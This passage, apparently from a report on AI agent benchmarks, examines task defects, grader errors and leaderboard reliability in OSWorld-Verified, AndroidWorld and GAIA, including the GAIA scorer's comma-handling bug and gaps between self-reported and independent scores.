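To check the model's work, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed by hand 56 of its major findings from 12 benchmarks, including OSWorld-Verified. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the rate of full agreement is the same for OSWorld, about 44 of the 60 tasks really are defective, or 12% of the benchmark, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

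But the model also misses problems. The automated audit found only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. In that test, the model also had records of agents' attempts, which it did not have for OSWorld. A model that only reads files also can't easily detect that a website has changed. The true share of defective tasks could therefore be higher than 12%.

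### Checking the verdicts

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) checked the graders' accuracy by having two people review a complete run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. The graders had passed it on 55.9% of the 361 tasks. One annotator found 37 tasks that had been wrongly failed and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Neither found any that had been wrongly passed. The usual causes of the errors were ambiguous instructions and tasks with several valid solutions.

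By the error formula for graders, this means the graders rejected about 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct work and accepted almost none of its incorrect work. The model's true success rate was about 65%, nine points higher than its score.

Some graders are too loose, as the zoom task shows, but they give a wrong score only when an agent makes the particular mistake that the check misses. An agent trying to zoom out a little usually succeeds. The result may not hold for an agent whose developer trained it on these graders.

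Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 57 attempts, all scored as failures, from three agents' published OSWorld-Verified runs. In 8 of these, the agent had completed the task, and 2 more came from broken tasks, so 17.5% of the verdicts were wrong. One task involved the computer's battery percentage, although the virtual machine has no battery. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 10% to 29%.

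The 57 attempts were part of a sample of 150 from five benchmarks. Two AI models judged every attempt from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The two human groups gave the same verdict 86% of the time. The share of wrong fails in those 104 cases ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on which group or model judged them. These cases were deliberately difficult, but they show that even a careful re-check can leave some disputes unsettled.

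Epoch AI's figure of 10% and Dong and colleagues' figure of 17.5% can describe the same benchmark, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of failures. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 run, for example, the 34 agreed false fails are 9% of all tasks but 21% of the failures.

The share of an agent's failures that are false can grow quickly as its score rises. An agent that scores 86% fails only about 50 tasks, so if 34 of those were false fails, they would be about two thirds of its failures. The real number is probably lower, since the maintainers have kept fixing tasks and a better agent may guess more of the intended readings. For the same reasons, a 10% defect rate does not strictly cap scores at 90%, and the best result on Yutori's copy of the official list is already 90.2%. Still, anyone who wants to know what the best agents cannot do should read their failed attempts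 before trusting the verdicts.

### The case for and against repairing in place

Epoch AI praises the effort to correct errors but objects to how the maintainers did it. Most benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks stay the same after release, but OSWorld changed a great deal in July 2025, and another 10% of the instructions had changed by the time of Epoch AI's review. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores go up even if the models are no better. Many people also still write "OSWorld" when they mean the corrected edition, so it can be unclear which edition a score comes from.

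XLANG Lab writes that in the July update it edited task descriptions only when absolutely necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the update affected most of the instructions. Small clarifications could explain part of the difference, since adding a file name to an instruction changes its text but barely changes the task.

The maintainers' best argument for changing the benchmark is that websites change, so an untouched task can become harder or impossible. XLANG Lab also tried to limit the disruption by changing graders before instructions, and it retested a range of agents on the corrected tasks to provide new scores for comparison. On the OSWorld website, the maintainers ask people who run the latest version to compare their results only with these new scores.

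This is a good argument when applied to tasks that rely on live web data, but Epoch AI estimates that those make up only about 10% of the benchmark. Most of the others use files and programs inside the virtual machine, which stay the same unless someone changes them. The maintainers could have corrected these tasks in occasional numbered releases, so that every score belonged to a known version.

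*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found problems in 28 tasks, roughly a third of the benchmark. More than half of those tasks had a mismatch between the instruction and the grader. In one, the grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction did not mention this. The Terminal-Bench team repaired the tasks and released the result as version 2.1. Older scores still belong to 2.0, and anyone who wants a direct comparison can run an older agent on 2.1. XLANG Lab also introduced a new name, OSWorld-Verified, but then kept changing the instructions under that name.

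Those later edits affected ten percent of the instructions, or about 36 tasks, so they could have raised a score by at most ten points, and only if every edit turned a fail into a pass. The real effect is probably much smaller. It cannot explain the rise from 12% in 2024 to around 90% in 2026, most of which must come from better agents, but it could easily explain a lead of two or three points between results published six months apart. The task files are on GitHub, which gives every revision its own identifier, so developers could remove most of this doubt by publishing the identifier with the score.

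## AndroidWorld's phone tasks and how they are checked

AndroidWorld avoids two weaknesses of OSWorld. Its apps keep their data on the phone, so a redesigned website can't break a task, and the grader usually computes the correct result for each attempt instead of relying on a stored gold file. Rawles and colleagues wrote 116 task templates for 20 apps. About half of the templates use the calendar, the system settings, the note-taking app Markor or the recipe app Broccoli. The rest involve text messages, expenses, maps, music and other everyday tasks.

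Most of the tasks are short. The step limit is about twice the number of steps a person needs, so an agent gets 10 steps to take a photo and 78 to merge three notes into a new one.

Every app had to work without a login, which rules out banking apps and most of the messaging apps that people use every day. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can deal with a login page. Most of the apps are open-source, so the team could install the same version each time. Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps are often harder to operate than popular ones because their interfaces are less polished. In one of them, the agent repeatedly searched for a "delete all" button that did not exist, when it should have deleted the notes one by one.

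### From template to task

One template reads "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". The words in curly brackets are parameters, which change from one attempt to the next. An attempt goes through these stages:

1. The benchmark draws a random phone number and a random message. A number called the seed controls the draw, and the same seed always gives the same parameters.
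2. A setup script deletes all text messages from the phone's database. It also sets the clock to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, so that words like "today" always mean the same date.
3. The benchmark puts the number and message into the template, and the agent receives the finished instruction.
4. When the agent stops, the grader opens the message database and searches for a message with that text to that number.
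5. A final script deletes the messages again, ready for the next task.

Other templates need more preparation. If the task is to delete a particular file, the setup script creates that file along with several others that should stay. The parameters can also set which category an expense belongs to, or whether to add text to a note or replace what is there. Varying the parameters can turn 116 templates into millions of different tasks.

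The grader determines the correct result from the same parameters used in the instruction. In OSWorld, anyone who changed the name or date in an instruction would often have to make a new gold file too.

### Reading the phone's own data

The graders get most of their data through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives access to a phone's files, settings and databases. Many apps store their records in SQLite databases. To check a new expense, the grader looks for a row with the right details in the expense app's database. For a Wi-Fi task it reads the system setting, and for a note in the Markor app it reads the text file.

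Database records are easier to check than OSWorld's documents, where details such as spacing can make a correct result look wrong. A calendar event has a title, time, length and description, and the instruction specifies all four.

An app update could break a grader, because each grader depends on how the app stores its data. Rawles and colleagues therefore run every task on a simulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and one fixed version of each app. This keeps the graders working, but agents in late 2026 are still being scored on phone software from 2023.

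Like OSWorld's graders, AndroidWorld's checks can miss mistakes. Under the simplified code for the text-message task, an agent would pass if it sent the right message but also texted a stranger, or if it used a different messaging app from the one the user named. For a task to delete calendar events, the check as summarized in print only tests whether those events are gone. The setup script adds other events, which a fuller check could use to catch an agent that emptied the whole calendar.

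Some tasks produce results that are never saved to a database, so the grader checks the text on the screen at the end of the attempt. For example, one task is to set a timer without starting it, and another is to enter a new contact's details without saving them. An agent that set the timer correctly and then went back to the home screen would probably fail, because the timer would no longer be visible.

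A few templates combine two jobs, such as writing a note and then texting its contents, and give half a point for each.

### Questions about what is on the phone

In *ScopeAct*, a paper on a phone agent of the same name, Zhang (2026) counts 25 templates in which the user asks a question instead of requesting a change. In one, the user asks which events are in the calendar on a certain date. The setup script adds events on that date and random extras only on other dates. The grader then compares the agent's answer with the titles of the events on the requested date. For other questions, it counts records or adds up a value.

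The instructions specify the form of the answer, for example "titles only" in a list with commas, or a quantity without abbreviations, so a simple text comparison can check it. An agent with the right answer can still be marked wrong for writing it differently. An agent can also pass by guessing, as in one template that asks whether a note is marked as a to-do item, where the answer is either "True" or "False".

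### The 2024 experiments

Rawles and colleagues built an agent called M3A to provide the first scores. At each step, it uses a list of the elements on the screen to choose an action. It then compares the screens before and after the action and writes a short summary of what happened, which serves as its memory. The best version used GPT-4 Turbo with the accessibility tree and completed 30.6% of the tasks. Adding screenshots reduced this to 25.4%. A simpler version, without the summaries or written advice on using a phone, completed 19.8%.

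The team also adapted SeeAct, an agent designed for desktop websites, and it completed 15.5% of the tasks. It had trouble with long presses and swipes. It recorded its actions but not their results, so it sometimes kept scrolling until it ran out of steps.

Two software engineers attempted the same tasks on the simulated phone, with one try at each, and succeeded about 80% of the time. Most of their failures happened because they misread the task or made a small mistake, such as using the wrong file extension. Two people are a weak basis for a "human level", and, like OSWorld's students, they were sometimes new to the apps.

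### What the random parameters revealed

M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds. To find out why the scores varied, Rawles and colleagues ran each of five templates 20 times with identical parameters and 20 times with new ones. The agent always failed to add an expense or edit a note when the parameters were identical, but sometimes succeeded at each task when they were new, and the differences were statistically significant.

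Part of this comes from the expense app, which lists its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" is visible from the start, but "Food" is not. M3A never scrolled the row, so it could add a housing expense but not a food expense, and a single seed would test only one of these. Similarly, replacing the text of a note takes more steps than adding a line at the top.

This is the best argument for random parameters. Someone who saw only the first seed might conclude that the agent could not use the expense app at all, and repeating the test with that seed would confirm the mistake. Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging over several seeds, though their own headline figure of 30.6% comes from a single seed. If developers always test on one seed, AndroidWorld becomes a fixed list of 116 tasks and loses its main advantage over OSWorld.

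### Graders that reject correct results

Six volunteers looked for bugs before AndroidWorld's release, and the team fixed more than 30. Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of all 116 templates since then.

The closest thing to an audit is part of Zhang's paper, which identifies five templates whose graders reject correct results:

- **Expenses from a note:** The agent has to copy expenses from a text file into the expense app. Each description in the file ends with "Reimbursable", but the grader expects it without that word. An agent that copies the text exactly fails.
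- **Merging notes:** Markor adds ".md" to the names of new files by default, but the grader expects a name with no extension.
- **Naming a recording:** The requested name already ends in ".m4a", and the grader adds the same extension a second time.
- **Maximum brightness (two templates):** The grader requires a value of 255, but the settings screen shows 100% for anything from 249 to 255.

Zhang wrote more lenient checks for these templates and applied them to eleven agents, each with 348 attempts (116 templates with three seeds). The new checks changed between 0 and 12 verdicts per agent, or at most 3.4 percentage points. They changed six verdicts for Zhang's own agent, ScopeAct, and twelve for Minitap, a competitor, so they don't seem designed to favor ScopeAct.

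Five templates make up 4% of AndroidWorld, whereas Epoch AI considers about 10% of OSWorld tasks invalid. But Zhang was comparing agents rather than looking for faulty tasks, as Epoch AI was, so other faults may remain. The new checks can also only change a fail to a pass, so they can't identify false passes.

Two of the five faults involve file extensions, which also caused problems for the engineers who tested the tasks. Some of their attempts may therefore have been wrongly marked as failures, in which case the human score should be a little higher than 80%.

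### Faults in the simulated phone

Tasks can also affect each other. *ColorAgent* (2025), a paper on another phone agent, describes how one task might leave the camera in video mode, which would be the wrong mode for the next. Its developers began resetting six apps, including the camera, the calendar and Chrome, before every task that used them. As they note, a good agent should cope with either mode, but the order of the tasks still shouldn't influence the score.

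Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, had the same problem when they replayed recorded attempts action by action. In 15 of 80 cases, the same actions did not lead to the same screen. A major cause was leftover data from earlier tasks, such as the record of recently used apps, which some menus list first. The simulated phone also draws its screen with a slight delay, so a screenshot can show it halfway through a change. The team excluded four of the 116 tasks from its own test set because problems with the environment made them unreliable.

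Lim and colleagues also tested 18 agents twice, once in an ordinary phone emulator and once in Docker, which packages the emulator with everything it needs to run. The two scores differed by no more than seven points for 12 of the agents, but one version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 48.3% to 23.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, since repeated runs of six agents in an identical setup never differed by more than 5.2 points.

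The maintainers do correct errors. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google-research/android_world issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's bug reports and code changes, lists a February 2025 fix for text that was sometimes cut off. This probably mattered for tasks that require the agent to copy text from a picture. But as of about autumn 2025, Rawles and colleagues had not published any numbered releases, so there was no version number to show which fixes were in place when a score was measured.

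AndroidWorld has no common corrected edition like OSWorld-Verified, and developers have instead repaired their own copies. ColorAgent's team resets apps, Zhang accepts more results, and Lim and colleagues changed the Docker version to make it more stable. Each change is sensible, but the resulting scores come from slightly different benchmarks.

### Scores above 90%

AndroidWorld's public leaderboard shows scores that developers submit themselves and that the maintainers do not verify. Most entries come from a single attempt at each task.

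Agentic frameworks have the highest scores. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, report 100% for their framework, Minitap. They list three others above 90%: DroidRun at 91.4%, AndroidVisionAgent at 94.8% and AGI-0 at 97.4%. They also describe Minitap as the first system to beat the human score of 80%, which their own table contradicts. The developers of Midscene, a tool for automating apps and websites, report 93.1% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the first attempt, and 97.4% if one success in three attempts is enough. They also changed AndroidWorld to reduce unstable results.

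Single models have scored above 80% on AndroidWorld. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 85.1% for Holo4-27B, which H Company released in September 2026. H Company measured this score itself, using its own harness and averaging two to four runs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has a reported score of 81.9%.

Agents usually score lower when tested by people other than their developers. Lim and colleagues used the Docker version to test 21 agents that already had published scores, and 20 scored lower than their developers had reported. The table shows some examples, along with Zhang's result for Minitap under the official step limits and original graders.

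| Agent | Kind | Developers' score | Score in an outside test | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitap | Framework | 100% | 77.6% | Zhang |
| FinalRun | Framework | 97.4% | 71.6% | Lim and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single model | 81.9% | 54.3% | Lim and colleagues |
| MAI-UI-8B | Single model | 70.7% | 51.7% | Lim and colleagues |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Single model | 69.0% | 66.4% | Lim and colleagues |
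| Qwen3-VL-8B | Single model | 47.6% | 54.3% | Lim and colleagues |

These gaps do not show that anyone reported false results. Lim and colleagues ran every framework with Gemini Flash 3.0, which may be weaker than the model its developers chose. Prompts also affect scores. In their test, Gemini Flash 3.5 scored 65.5% with a prompt written for Qwen3-VL, almost 28 points below Midscene's first-attempt result with what appears to be the same model. But if developers tune the harness to suit their agent and then publish one of their better runs, outside scores will tend to be lower, as they are here.

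Favreau and colleagues developed Minitap, which achieved a perfect score, from a simple agent that completed 64% of the tasks. They sorted the simple agent's 42 failures by cause and designed a remedy for each. In 12 cases, for example, the agent failed to enter text correctly and did not detect the error, so Minitap now reads the field again after typing. That check should help in any app. But once a team has used the 116 tasks to find and fix its agent's failures, its score on the same tasks is weaker evidence of how the agent will do on new ones.

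Zhang tested Minitap with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on three seeds. Minitap scored 92.8% with up to 100 actions per task and the more lenient graders. The 77.6% in the table comes from the same attempts, but counts as successes only those that finished within the official step limit and passed the original graders. Zhang applied this limit afterwards, so the agent could not adapt to it. Minitap is a strong agent, but these results suggest that it does not complete every task with every model, seed and step limit.

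An unverified leaderboard can still show what an agent can do under conditions its developers chose, but it is a poor guide to which of two agents is better. Published records of the agents' actions help because other people can check them. One early set of records included tasks labelled as successes in which the agent had acted incorrectly, and its developers later corrected one of the labels.

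The most convincing evidence of progress comes from Zhang's test of M3A, a simple harness from 2024, with a new model. Using screenshots, M3A scored 25.4% with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and 79.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol in 2026, even under the official limits. The 2026 score is about the same as the two engineers' score. The text-only version rose from 30.6% to 72.1%. Screenshots lowered the score in 2024 but raised it in 2026, which suggests that models have become much better at understanding what is on a screen.

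### What high scores can still distinguish

Each task is worth 0.86 percentage points, so an agent that scores 97.4% has failed three tasks, fewer than the five templates with known grading faults. Chance can also easily account for a difference of a few tasks, so there is little reason to prefer an agent that scores 97% to one that scores 94%.

Developers usually publish only an agent's total score on AndroidWorld, which makes it hard to tell which tasks the best agents fail. A Stanford database has results for each task, but it covers only three agents.

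The 19 templates that human testers rated as hard still separate good agents. In Zhang's test with the longer limits, ScopeAct and Minitap scored 97.8% and 97.3% on the easy tasks, but 93.0% and 80.7% on the hard ones. The hard-task scores rest on only 57 attempts per agent, and ScopeAct is Zhang's own design, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Agents with similar scores can also differ greatly in price and speed. ScopeAct uses a large model to plan and a small, fast one to choose most of the taps. It cost about 10 cents and took 98 seconds per task, compared with 54 cents and 230 seconds for Minitap. For someone who wants an agent to handle hundreds of errands, price and speed probably matter more than a few points of success rate.

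Lim and colleagues used the same tasks to test how well agents recover from another agent's mistakes. They took 80 failed attempts, identified the first mistake in each, and restored the phone to its state just after that mistake. A different agent then took over, without being told that anything had gone wrong. Starting these tasks from the beginning, the phone-control model GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 56% and Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 51%. Starting from the mistake, GUI-Owl completed only 33%, while Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 54%. GUI-Owl scores slightly higher on the ordinary AndroidWorld test, but Gemini Flash 3.8 would be the better choice for taking over a task that has already gone wrong.

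## GAIA's questions and exact-match scoring

An agent on GAIA has to find information rather than change anything on a computer or phone, and the grader checks only its final answer. By 2023, language models could already beat most people on some tests of law and chemistry, and many benchmark builders were responding with harder exams. Mialon and colleagues, who wrote GAIA that year, instead chose questions that an ordinary person could answer with a web browser and some patience, but that require getting several steps in a row right.

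One example question in the GAIA paper comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. It asks how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The agent has to get the fat content from the photograph, find the standard in an old version of a Wikipedia article, and work out the difference in percent. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them gives the wrong number. The gold answer is +4.6.

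Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to "proof of work", a computer security technique in which a solution takes a lot of effort to find but almost none to check. An agent that misreads the photograph is unlikely to arrive at +4.6 by luck, so a correct short answer can be good evidence that every step was right. A multiple-choice test gives weaker evidence, since an agent can easily pick the correct option through faulty reasoning.

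### The questions and their levels

The GAIA team wrote a first batch of questions and gave them to paid annotators as examples for writing more. Each question had to rest on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia or an attached file, unless it was a self-contained puzzle. The answer had to be short and unambiguous, could not already exist online in plain text, and was not supposed to change over time. These requirements made many questions more fussily worded than anything a real user would type. Writing and checking each question took about two hours.

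The 466 questions fall into three levels, according to how many steps and tools the annotators needed. The GAIA paper announced 166 public questions and 300 with private answers, but the current sets have 165 and 301. The table's counts for the public validation set come from *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), which reports tests of agents on those questions, and the test counts are the remainder.

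| Level | Typical work | All questions | Validation set (public answers) | Test set (private answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and five steps | 146 | 53 | 93 |
| 2 | Several tools and about five to ten steps | 245 | 86 | 159 |
| 3 | Any number of tools and steps | 75 | 26 | 49 |

These definitions are loose. The question about enrolment in a clinical trial is Level 1, although the annotator took eight steps to answer it, from searching for "nih" on Google to scrolling down a table on the trial's page.

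A typical Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut and their NASA astronaut group, then look up how long each member had spent in space as of August 2023. It must then name the member with the least time, excluding anyone who never flew, and give that time in minutes. The gold answer is "White; 5876".

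The public set has so few Level 3 questions that a large percentage gap between two agents can be weak evidence that one is better. *Agent Behavior as Code* compares two agents that scored 57.7% and 46.2% on these questions. The difference was three questions and was not statistically significant.

### How the scorer compares answers

The standard prompt tells the agent to explain its thoughts and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by the answer. The answer should be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question says otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, and words should have no articles or abbreviations.

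The scorer is a short Python program that Hugging Face hosts with the leaderboard. It looks at the gold answer first and chooses one of three comparisons:

1. If Python can read the gold answer as a number, the scorer deletes any dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to read the rest as a number too. The two numbers must be exactly equal. If the agent's answer contains anything else, such as a unit written as a word, the conversion fails and so does the answer.
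2. If the gold answer is not a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, and fails the agent if they have different numbers of parts. Otherwise it compares the parts in order, as numbers where the gold part is a number and as text where it is not. For text, it ignores spaces and capital letters but not punctuation.
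3. In all other cases, the scorer compares the two answers as text, ignoring spaces, capital letters and punctuation.

The table shows the result of applying these rules to some possible answers to questions in the paper.

| Gold answer | Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 participants | Fail | "participants" prevents conversion to a number |
| 89706.00 | $89,706 | Pass | The scorer deletes the dollar sign and comma |
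| +4.6 | 4.6% | Pass | Both become the number 4.6 |
| Saint Petersburg | saint petersburg. | Pass | Capitals and the full stop don't count |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | Fail | The scorer does not expand abbreviations |
| orange, white | Orange; White | Pass | Commas and semicolons both separate parts |
| orange, white | white, orange | Fail | The order is different |
| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Fail | The extra comma makes three parts instead of two |

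The scorer gives no partial credit. An agent that names the correct astronaut but gets the time wrong by one minute scores zero on that question.

Most of these verdicts are reasonable, because the prompt or the question specifies the format. For example, the question with the answer "orange, white" asks for the colours in alphabetical order, and the one about Saint Petersburg asks for the city's name without abbreviations. Mialon and colleagues found that models as good as GPT-4 followed the format easily.

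### Correct answers that fail

The scorer mishandles thousands separators. It deletes commas from the agent's number, but not from the gold answer before deciding what kind of answer it is. The documentation for NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, a copy of the public questions for the company's own testing software, gives the example of a gold answer written as "3,676". Python can't read this as a number because of the comma, so the scorer treats it as a list with two parts, 3 and 676.

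An agent that follows the prompt writes 3676, without a comma, and fails because its answer has only one part. An agent that ignores the prompt and writes 3,676 passes, and so would one that wrote the wrong number, "3; 676".

Deleting the commas from a gold answer like this one would fix the problem, but NEAR AI recommends keeping the scorer "bug-for-bug identical" so that new results remain comparable with published ones. This is sensible for comparing an agent with the leaderboard, but it leaves a known false fail in the benchmark.

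Steel.dev's listing of GAIA words the astronaut question differently from the published paper. Its version asks for commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes. An agent given that version but scored against the gold answer "White; 5876" would fail for following the instructions.

Articles cause a similar problem. The prompt tells agents not to use "a", "an" or "the", but the scorer never removes these words from either answer. If a gold answer were "the river", an agent that followed the prompt and wrote "river" would fail. Two answers in the validation set require an article. They can lower a careful agent's score by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is little compared with the other errors in the set but enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores.

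The scoring can also accept wrong answers. The text comparison ignores all punctuation, so it treats the programming languages C, C++ and C# as the same answer. But such cases must be rare among questions with short factual answers, and the more serious risk is that an agent gets the right answer by the wrong method.

Stanford's Hazy Research group includes GAIA in its testing software and uses a language model to judge answers that fail the exact match. This should allow answers such as "90 participants", but it brings back the judging errors that Mialon and colleagues wanted to avoid. The software's scores are also not directly comparable with the official scorer's, and will probably be a little higher.

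### Where the human score comes from

In the paper's best-known result, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Mialon and colleagues got the human figure from checking the questions, not from a separate test.

Two new annotators independently answered each of 623 newly written questions. Both agreed with the original answer on 55% of them, one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%. The team counted a question as valid if both agreed, or if one agreed and the other had clearly made a mistake, and 68% of the questions qualified. The team repaired the others where it could and removed the rest. The human score is the share of these annotators' answers that were correct, counting only the valid questions.

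Across all 623 questions, the checkers' answers matched the original 68.5% of the time. Most of the difference between this and 92% presumably comes from bad questions, which it would be unfair to count against the checkers. But their answers helped to decide which questions they were scored on, so a question that both checkers got wrong could never lower the human score, even if there was nothing wrong with the question.

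The size of this effect depends on whether people tend to fail the same questions. Suppose each checker gets a sound question wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other. Leaving out the questions that both got wrong reduces the measured error rate to

*e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*²) = *e* / (1 + *e*)

A measured error rate of 8% then implies a true rate of about 8.7%, so the human score would be less than one point too high. If some questions are harder than others, the overestimate is larger, especially at Level 3, where only 47% of the new questions were valid as written.

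All the annotators lived in the United States, and the paper lists only university degrees under their academic backgrounds, so the checkers were also not a random sample of the public. The 92% is a fair estimate of how often a paid, educated person answers a well-made GAIA question correctly, so it is a better human baseline than the scores of OSWorld's students or AndroidWorld's two engineers, who were often learning the software as they worked.

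### From 15% to 93%

The 15% for GPT-4 was generous in that the researchers picked suitable plugins by hand for each question, because ChatGPT could not yet choose its own. They call the result an "oracle" estimate of what the model might do with better tools. Without plugins, GPT-4 correctly answered 9% of the Level 1 questions. AutoGPT, an early agent that used GPT-4 and selected its tools automatically, correctly answered 14% of the Level 1 questions but almost none at Level 2.

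The team also typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results contained enough information to work out the answer. It did for 7% of Level 1 questions and none of the others, which suggests that the annotators mostly followed the instruction to avoid answers that were already online.

GAIA scores rose quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved romeodean's question *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (2024) at 65.12%. By June 2026, the top entry on GAIA's test leaderboard had reached 93.36%, or 281 of 301 questions. The entry belongs to the company CustomGPT.ai, which reports its results for each level in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026).

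| Level | People, 2023 | Average time per person | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | CustomGPT.ai, 2026 (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% | 89.8% |
| All | 92% | | 15% | 93.4% |

The top agent now matches or slightly outperforms the human checkers at every difficulty level. The comparison is imperfect because the people and the agent answered different selections of questions. Still, the best system in 2023 answered no Level 3 questions correctly, and the top agent now fails only 5 of 49.

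CustomGPT.ai built a harness around existing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rather than training a new one. The harness checks every action and intermediate result, and it has fallbacks for when a source fails. For instance, it has seven ways to fetch a web page. The company says the project cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 for running the models. According to Steel.dev, most of the other top entries also combine several models, so the score can't be credited to any one model.

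The order at the top of the leaderboard means very little. Walker's *GAIA (General AI Assistants)* reproduces the official results from 15 July 2026, when the top five entries scored between 92.0% and 93.4%. First and fifth place were four questions apart, and CustomGPT.ai held both. A developer who submits several versions of a system also has more chances of a lucky run. The live leaderboard has gained newer entries since then, but there is not much room left above 93%.

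### Scores on the public questions

GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative". They don't say why, but the set's answers are public, along with the annotators' step-by-step solutions, so an agent can score well by finding or remembering them.

Researchers still report validation scores because they can calculate these themselves and examine each mistake. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page reports scores on all 165 validation questions, but others leave some out. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), a paper on research agents, compares methods in one table even though some of them answered only a text-only subset of 103 questions. NEAR AI has a different subset of 152 questions, which excludes those that require understanding images, audio or video. A "GAIA score" can therefore come from at least four different sets of questions.

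The score also depends on how attempts are counted. The company Leni first reported a score of 77.6% for its business assistant. In the company's own paper, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) explains that this figure mixed single attempts at some questions with the best of several attempts at others. After rerunning the official scorer on every stored answer, the company corrected the score to 75.2% for single attempts. The score rises to 83.0% if a question counts as correct when any attempt succeeded, but this figure is of little use to a customer, who would not know which attempt to believe.

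### Errors in the validation set

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as web pages changed or disappeared. They took precautions, such as writing "as of August 2023" into a question or choosing sources that seemed likely to last, and suggested removing broken questions every year.

*GAIA-Verified* (July 2026) is one person's audit of the GAIA validation set, posted on Hugging Face. The auditor judged 27 of the 165 tasks (16.4%) defective, removed 18 that seemed beyond repair, and corrected wrong gold answers for the other 9. The resulting set has 147 tasks, with the original questions and scorer unchanged.

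The audit gives four causes:

- The source has changed or disappeared since the annotator used it. Some databases have recalculated their figures or filled in old records, and some websites have deleted pages or withdrawn features.
- The question, read literally, leads to a different answer from the one the annotator recorded.
- The annotator's answer was already wrong in 2023.
- The gold answer breaks the benchmark's own format rules. This is the problem with the two answers that require an article.

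Changed sources and faulty wording account for most of the defects, and plain annotator errors for only a minority.

The audit's verdicts deserve some caution because they come from one person, and its description mentions no second reviewer. Mialon and colleagues had two people check every question, and Epoch AI used two reviewers for at least part of OSWorld. Some of the audit's verdicts are easier to defend than others. The two format errors follow directly from the prompt and the scorer's code, and anyone can compare a changed web page with an archived copy if one exists. Whether a question "literally" leads to another answer is more a matter of opinion.

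However, the auditor has made the work easy to check. The evidence for every verdict is in a public repository, and each corrected task keeps its original answer in an extra column, so a user who disagrees can change it back. On GAIA's Hugging Face discussion page, several users had already reported wrong answers, including those to at least four specific validation questions. These reports are not proof, but they give the audit some independent support. The overall error rate is also close to the estimates for OSWorld, which range from about 10% to 16%. The figure of 27 is probably about right, even if other reviewers would dispute some cases and add a few.

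If all 27 verdicts are correct, an agent that gave the true answer to every validation question could score as little as 83.6%. It might score higher if it found an old copy of a page or guessed which reading of a question the annotator meant. But if an agent scores well above 84% on the original validation set, readers should ask how it arrived at the recorded answers.

It is unclear how far this applies to the test set, which outsiders can't audit in the same way because its answers are private. If it had the same defect rate, about 49 of its 301 questions would be defective. CustomGPT.ai's agent failed only 20 questions, so it would have matched the recorded answer on at least 29 of those 49. That would be surprising if most of those answers were wrong or no longer possible to find. The test set may have fewer defects, strong agents may be good at guessing what an annotator meant, or developers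 may have gradually adapted their systems to the test set over many submissions. The leaderboard score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a GAIA score measures

The annotators reported that 355 of the 466 questions (76%) require web browsing. About a third require running code or doing calculations, 30% involve images, audio or video, and 28% involve reading files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. Many questions need more than one of these. Only 32, mostly puzzles and similar questions, require no tools beyond a language model.

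NEAR AI concludes that GAIA scores "mostly reflect" whether an agent has a working way to search for and fetch pages, and recommends comparing agents only when they use the same search and fetch tools. This may be slightly overstated, since an agent with a perfect search tool must still decide what to look for and combine what it finds. But a good model will do badly if websites block its browser, and a better search service can raise a score without any change to the model.

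One example in the paper shows how much search can matter. The question is where the Vietnamese moth specimens that Kuznetzov described, and that Nedoshivina discussed in a 2010 paper, ended up. GPT-4 without browsing replied that it could not look this up. With browsing, it made a single search and found a catalogue whose title gives their location, the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg, so it needed very little reasoning.

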